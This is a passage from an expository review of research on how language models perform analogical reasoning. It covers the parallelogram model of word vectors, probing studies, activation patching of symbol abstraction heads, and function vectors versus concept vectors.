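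| Intervention | Changes a state while the network is running and checks the answer | The changed part affects the answer | What that part represents, unless the change alters only one thing |

### The parallelogram model

The best-known idea about the geometry of analogy is much older than language models. In 1973, David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space and that a relation is the step from one point to another. To complete "a is to b as c is to what?", a person takes the step that leads from a to b and starts it from c. The answer d should then be near

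c + b − a,

which makes the four points the corners of a parallelogram.

In this example with invented positions, the question is "man is to woman as king is to what?" The predicted point is (5, 1) + (1, 2) − (1, 1) = (5, 2).

| Word | Position | Distance from (5, 2) | Distance from king |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 1) | 4.12 | 4.00 |
| woman | (1, 2) | 4.00 | 4.12 |
| king | (5, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
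| queen | (6, 3) | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| emperor | (7, 1) | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| castle | (9, 1) | 4.12 | 4.00 |

The word nearest the predicted point is "king", which is already in the question. A program that rules out the three given words returns "queen".

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that this arithmetic could work with positions learned from text. Their method, word2vec, gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, that depends on the words that tend to appear near it. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen", although nobody had trained the vectors on analogies.

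*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes two criticisms of such results. In 2016, Tal Linzen noted that the predicted point is often closest to one of the given words, as it is to "king" in the table, so the expected answer appears only because the program excludes those words. In 2017, Anna Rogers and colleagues found that success depended more on how similar the given words were to one another than on the relation. A program that ignored "man" and "woman" and chose the nearest neighbour of "king" would also answer "queen" if the vocabulary lacked "emperor". With "emperor" included, the two methods give different answers, much as matching by looks and matching by relations do in a cross-mapped problem.

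### Good answers without parallelograms inside

People's answers also seemed to be evidence against the parallelogram model. In 2020, Joshua Peterson and colleagues found that similarity to c accounted for the full range of people's answers better than the parallelogram did. Liu and colleagues suspected this was because people are not very good at producing analogies. They gave Peterson's 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini, and asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well each answer preserved the relation.

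Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people, though by 0.18 points at most. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models suggested "shock", which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answer to each problem, so the models scored higher mainly because many of people's less common answers were weak.

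The models' advantage was greatest where their answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did. Liu and colleagues measured the fit in GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, by the cosine similarity between the step from a to b and the step from c to d. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Similarity between c and d did not explain the advantage, and greater similarity went with a slightly smaller advantage. The nearest neighbour of c may therefore help predict which word someone will say, but the parallelogram is a better guide to whether the word is a good answer.

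These measurements used GloVe vectors, which are not part of the language models. Liu and colleagues also looked for parallelograms in the internal vectors of the four models with public weights, but found little sign of them. A rise of one standard deviation in GloVe's parallelogram fit went with a rise of 0.193 standard deviations in people's ratings. For the models' own vectors, the rise in ratings was between 0.033 and 0.094 standard deviations. In Marr's terms, the parallelogram partly describes what a good answer is, but it is not the algorithm that produces the answer. However, a model's internal vectors also encode grammar, position and much else, so a parallelogram in a few of their dimensions could be hard to detect in the full vectors.

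### A correspondence as a vector

Minegishi and colleagues did find parallelogram-like arithmetic inside their small transformers, which were trained on two sets of invented entities with identical relations. A transformer represents each item of its input as a vector, which every layer updates. Its attention heads carry information from one position in the input to another. To prompt the network for an entity's counterpart, the researchers input the entity followed by a special symbol, f. Their standard setup uses one layer, one attention head and ten entities in each set.

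The researchers tracked three measures during training:

- The total squared distance between counterparts fell substantially before the network began to supply missing counterparts.
- The attention head began to carry more information from the entity to the position of f, also before the answers improved.
- The step from each entity to its counterpart came to point in the same direction as the vector for f, at the same time as the answers improved.

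The network therefore seems to find the counterpart by adding f to the entity. If f were (0, 3), for example, an entity at (2, 1) would have its counterpart at (2, 4). Fintan Costello criticized Leech and colleagues' network, arguing that a fixed addition cannot represent a relation that holds in both directions. That isn't a problem here, because f always leads from the first set to the second.

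The comparison of relations, if "comparison" is the right word, happens during training rather than in this addition. Training gives entities with the same relations matching positions, much as it aligned the Stripes and the Solids. But Minegishi and colleagues also saw counterparts move closer together in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, when both sets were new to the models and appeared only in the prompt. The counterparts moved closer in the later layers, and the probability of the right answer rose as they did. No weights changed, so these models must have aligned the sets while processing the prompt.

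Most of this evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. Something else could be changing both the distances and the answers, and distances also change when all the vectors grow or shrink. By default, the researchers hold back only one of the ten correspondences per run. Real analogies don't come with a symbol that means "find the counterpart", although some networks also learned a harder version of the task without one.

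### Resemblance under the name of analogy

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, explain mathematically how training can align two items, but they mean something different by analogy. They use the broad definition, in which an analogical argument infers that two things known to share some properties also share a further one. For example, a model learns that chairs are used for resting, that sofas are used for resting and that sofas are furniture, and is then tested on whether it says that chairs are furniture. They say their definition also covers "a is to b as c is to d" if each pair counts as one thing, but their proofs and experiments concern single things that share a property.

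The proofs are about a simplified one-layer transformer in which the vectors for "chair" and "sofa" start at right angles. Learning to answer "resting" for both makes their internal vectors point in almost the same direction, so whatever the output layer then learns about sofas also applies to chairs. Rumelhart's network came to represent canaries and robins similarly in much the same way.

The order of training matters. The network succeeds if it learns all the facts together, or if it learns what chairs and sofas share before it learns that sofas are furniture. It does no better than chance if it first learns that chairs are for resting and sofas are furniture, and only later that sofas are for resting too. That failure is partly built into the proof, because after the first phase Xu and colleagues stop training the layer that could align the vectors. But a GPT-2 model they trained in the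 ordinary way also failed. The table shows how often each model drew the inference.

| Order of training | GPT-2, invented items | Llama-3-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts together | 100% | 73% | 85% | 84% |
| Shared property first | 100% | 86% | 72% | 75% |
| Shared property completed last | 0.7% | 53% | 33% | 34% |

In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between the paired items was 0.995, 0.80 and 0.43 in the three conditions. The other models had already been trained on ordinary text and may have learned from it that chairs are furniture. This could explain why they didn't fail completely when the shared property came last.

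The same mechanism can chain two facts. If the network learns that a leads to b and that b leads to c, it can infer that a leads to c, provided its training also includes the seemingly trivial fact that b leads to b. GPT-2 drew 99.7 per cent of these inferences when its training included that fact and none when it didn't. Xu and colleagues therefore treat chaining as a form of analogy. Minegishi and colleagues treat it as a different ability, partly because their networks learned it earlier and under a wider range of conditions. The disagreement is mostly about the word "analogy". Xu and colleagues apply it to inferences that depend on resemblance, while Minegishi and colleagues require an inference to carry over the relations between several entities, and an inference can do the first without the second.

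### What probes find

McGovern and colleagues compared what a probe could read from small Llama models with what the same models could do when prompted. One task was to recognise stories that illustrate the same proverb. The other was to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as those translated as "health might be wounded" and "life might die". Scores are mean average precision, which is 1 when every true match ranks above every false one.

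| | Parallel stories | Parallel phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a small Llama model | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Small Llama model, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Distance between the phrases in the text | – | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The third row suggests a simpler explanation for the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 than McGovern and colleagues' view that the small model has knowledge it cannot use. Parallel phrases usually occur close together, so the probe could score well from each phrase's position in the sermon. The researchers shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove this clue, so the probe had information that the prompted model lacked. On the stories, which are much closer to analogies in the relational sense, the probe did no better than the prompt. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the small models encode analogies between stories that prompting fails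 to reveal.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, had more success using stories and a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each problem had a base story, an analogous story and a distractor that shared more of the base's nouns. Probes on the middle layers distinguished the analogous story from the distractor with an average accuracy of 82.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

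The same researchers also looked for correspondences between individual words. They compared the words' internal vectors and counted two words as a match if each was the other's most similar word in the opposite story. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose the right story, the base story had more matches with the analogous story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When the model chose wrongly, the base story had more matches with the distractor in most layers.

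These matches resemble the one-to-one correspondences of structure mapping. But Lee and colleagues did not alter the matches to see whether the model's choice would change. The model might use the matches to compare the stories, or the words might become similar because the model has already detected the stories' common theme.

### Blocking and repairing an analogy

Lee and colleagues did intervene on simpler problems, such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to what?" They used three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Before the main tests, they removed problems for which a model lacked the facts or didn't require the first pair. They then blocked the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, from taking information from earlier items, one item at a time. Blocking either Jane Austen or *1984* in the middle and upper layers clearly reduced accuracy, while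 blocking *Persuasion* made little difference. By those layers, the position of "Jane Austen" seems to hold the information about the first pair that the model uses to answer.

To find out what was stored there, the researchers copied the internal state into another prompt that led the model to describe it in words. The relation "author of" showed up much more often in problems the model solved than in those it failed, while facts about the individual items showed up about equally often in both. This is only a correlation, and an obscure relation might be hard both to decode and to apply.

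The researchers then tried to repair wrong answers in two ways. They first replaced the opening pair with one from a problem the model had solved, keeping the relation the same. This corrected 32 to 38 per cent of the errors, depending on the model. For the remaining errors, they copied the internal state of the second item ("Jane Austen") to the position of "as", which corrected 26 to 38 per cent of those. Together, the two repairs corrected 50 to 62 per cent of the original errors.

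The second kind of repair added nothing to the prompt, so the model must already have had the useful information. It had apparently identified the relation but not passed it on. With shuffled alphabets, GPT-4 seemed to have trouble mainly recognising the relation, whereas these models also had trouble applying it. The second set of figures is probably somewhat high because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best. Copying states from unrelated words would show how many answers improve merely because something has changed.

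### Roles that are independent of words

The strongest causal evidence comes from a task much like the one Marcus gave to infants. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of randomly chosen words or pieces of words. The model then had to finish a third example made of new ones, and it was right 95 per cent of the time. The researchers propose that three groups of attention heads do this in sequence:

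1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the items in an example and label each one by its role, A or B.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the labels in the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* look up which item has that role in the new example.

They tested the first step by activation patching, which means copying an internal state from one run of the model into another. These prompts show the idea with syllables and only one example each:

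```
prompt 1:   ga ti ga    wo fe __    (ABA, so the answer is wo)
prompt 2:   ti ga ga    fe wo __    (ABB, so the answer is wo)
```

The third syllable is *ga* in both prompts, but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. The researcher runs prompt 2, saves the output of certain heads at that *ga*, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes prompt 1. This should change nothing if the heads code only the syllable, but if they code its role, the model should now treat prompt 1 as an ABB pattern and answer *fe*. Since *fe* is the wrong answer to both prompts, the inserted output can't produce it by simply carrying over the answer to prompt 2. Yang and colleagues found a few heads whose output shifted the model towards the predicted answer.

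They also switched off the heads with the largest effects, one after another. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three groups. When they switched off heads with little effect in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same drop. So the heads with the largest effects are necessary for the task and can also change its outcome.

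In the first two groups, items with the same role produced similar outputs, but the outputs also retained some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why a problem's content affects language models' reasoning, as it does people's. The patching tests used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, and tested only one relation, sameness.

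### Where the roles come from

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on ABA and ABB patterns to find out when such roles develop. They averaged the internal states separately for many ABA examples and many ABB examples, which cancels out most of what is specific to individual items. They then subtracted one average from the state for a new example and added the other. The flip rate is how often this made the network give exactly the answer the other pattern required.

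| What they varied | Less varied training | Flip rate | More varied training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of different symbols | 100 | 5% | 500 | nearly 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 symbols | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of symbols that always had the same role | All | about 0% | None | 98% |

The last row shows why it can help to test inside a network as well as score its answers. All these networks were almost perfectly accurate on new examples like those in training, including the networks with a flip rate near zero. If a symbol always has role A, a network can learn that fact about the symbol instead of comparing it with its neighbours. With 100 symbols, networks trained with fixed roles failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

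The design of the network made little difference. A network without attention, which received the whole sequence at once, also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that the mechanism comes from the transformer's architecture. But this network has no separate state for each position, so the researchers had to change its entire internal state. Its flip rate therefore shows that it codes the pattern independently of the symbols, but not that it labels particular symbols as A or B. Li and Webb say it is still unclear how this network does the task.

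The small transformers also had only the first of Llama's three stages, the symbol abstraction heads. They applied the pattern to the new example by gradually rotating their internal vectors, so that either the A item or the B item was where the output layer would read it. Two networks can evidently learn to represent the same roles but use them differently.

### Vectors that carry a relation

ABA patterns involve only sameness. For relations such as "opposite of", researchers have studied function vectors, which two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, identified in language models in 2023. When a prompt contains the pairs hot–cold and big–small, followed by "clean", a few attention heads produce a vector that represents what the pairs have in common. Adding this vector to the model's state in another prompt can make the model produce an opposite there too.

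To find the heads, researchers replace the first word of each pair, as in house–cold and eagle–small, so that the examples no longer show opposites. Then they insert one head's average output from intact prompts and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises. Yang and colleagues found that the heads with high scores on this kind of test were largely the same as their symbolic induction heads, with a correlation of 0.82.

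*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether these vectors represent the relation itself. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), had defined an abstract representation as one that stays the same when the language or format changes. The 2026 study used seven relations, four models and three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. Function vectors for the same relation were almost at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Vectors for different relations in the same kind of format had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 in Llama 3.1 70B, so the format affected them much more than the relation did.

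The researchers then selected heads a second way, by how consistently their outputs grouped prompts by relation, regardless of format. They call the sum of the selected heads' outputs a concept vector. Depending on the model, the top 20 heads from the two methods had between zero and four in common.

A steering test shows the practical difference. The prompt mixes English opposites with French translations and ends with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B normally continues with the start of the French word for "salty" and gives "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. The table shows which continuation gained most when the researchers added a vector for "opposite".

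| Where the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | the start of a French word for sweet, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions carried over the format of beginning an answer with a bracket, while the concept vector carried over the relation in every case. But concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, and the attention heads used to build them did not restore the correct answer when the prompt was corrupted. Concept vectors seem able to strengthen a relation that is already active in the model, but not to introduce one.

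Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models form abstract representations of relations but rely mainly on more format-specific ones to answer. This complicates the findings about Llama's symbolic heads, because those heads are largely the same ones that produce function vectors. Yang and colleagues used only one format, so they could not tell whether the roles A and B would be represented the same way in another.

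### Does this count as a mapping?

These studies support the relational definition for some narrow tasks. Llama applies the pattern in *ga ti ga* to items that share nothing else with it, and Lee and colleagues' models transfer the relation "author of" from one book to another, even after controls for shortcuts. The studies may also support the mechanistic definition, depending on how strictly we apply its requirements. Hummel and Holyoak described these as separable roles and fillers, temporary binding, and a process that constructs a mapping.

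| Requirement | Reading on which models meet it | Reading on which they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Separable roles and fillers | Patching changes an item's role in Llama and leaves the item itself alone. | The role labels still contain traces of the item, and function vectors mix the relation with the format. |
| Temporary binding | The items are random, so Llama has to link them to roles afresh in each prompt and look them up later. | The only relation in the ABA task is sameness, and none of the interventions tested whether a model keeps track of who chases whom. |
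| A process that constructs a mapping | Llama's heads link the gap in the new example to the matching places in earlier ones, and words in analogous stories pair off one to one. | The examples all have the same three-place layout, so there is little to work out, and the pairing of words in stories is only a correlation. |

On the ABA task, the generous reading is convincing for the first two requirements. Traces of the item in a role label are a weak reason to reject this reading, since LISA also lets the attributes of objects affect a match. Li and Webb found further evidence of binding in small networks that read sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". The networks gave each name and its adjective a shared internal label that did not depend on the words, and swapping the labels swapped the answers.

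The evidence on mapping better supports the strict reading. An analogy such as the one between water flow and heat flow has several relations, and a solver has to work out which elements correspond. None of the interventions tested whether the network does this. The vector account of Minegishi and colleagues doesn't show it either, because adding the same f to every entity applies a mapping that the network already has. The resemblance that Xu and colleagues studied needs no mapping.

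Researchers could test whether the model uses a mapping in the story problems by altering its internal vectors so that "water" in the first story pairs with "lungs" in the second instead of "air". They could then ask several questions that require the model to apply facts from one story to the other. If the model uses a mapping, all of its answers that involve water should change to fit the new pairing, while the others stay the same.
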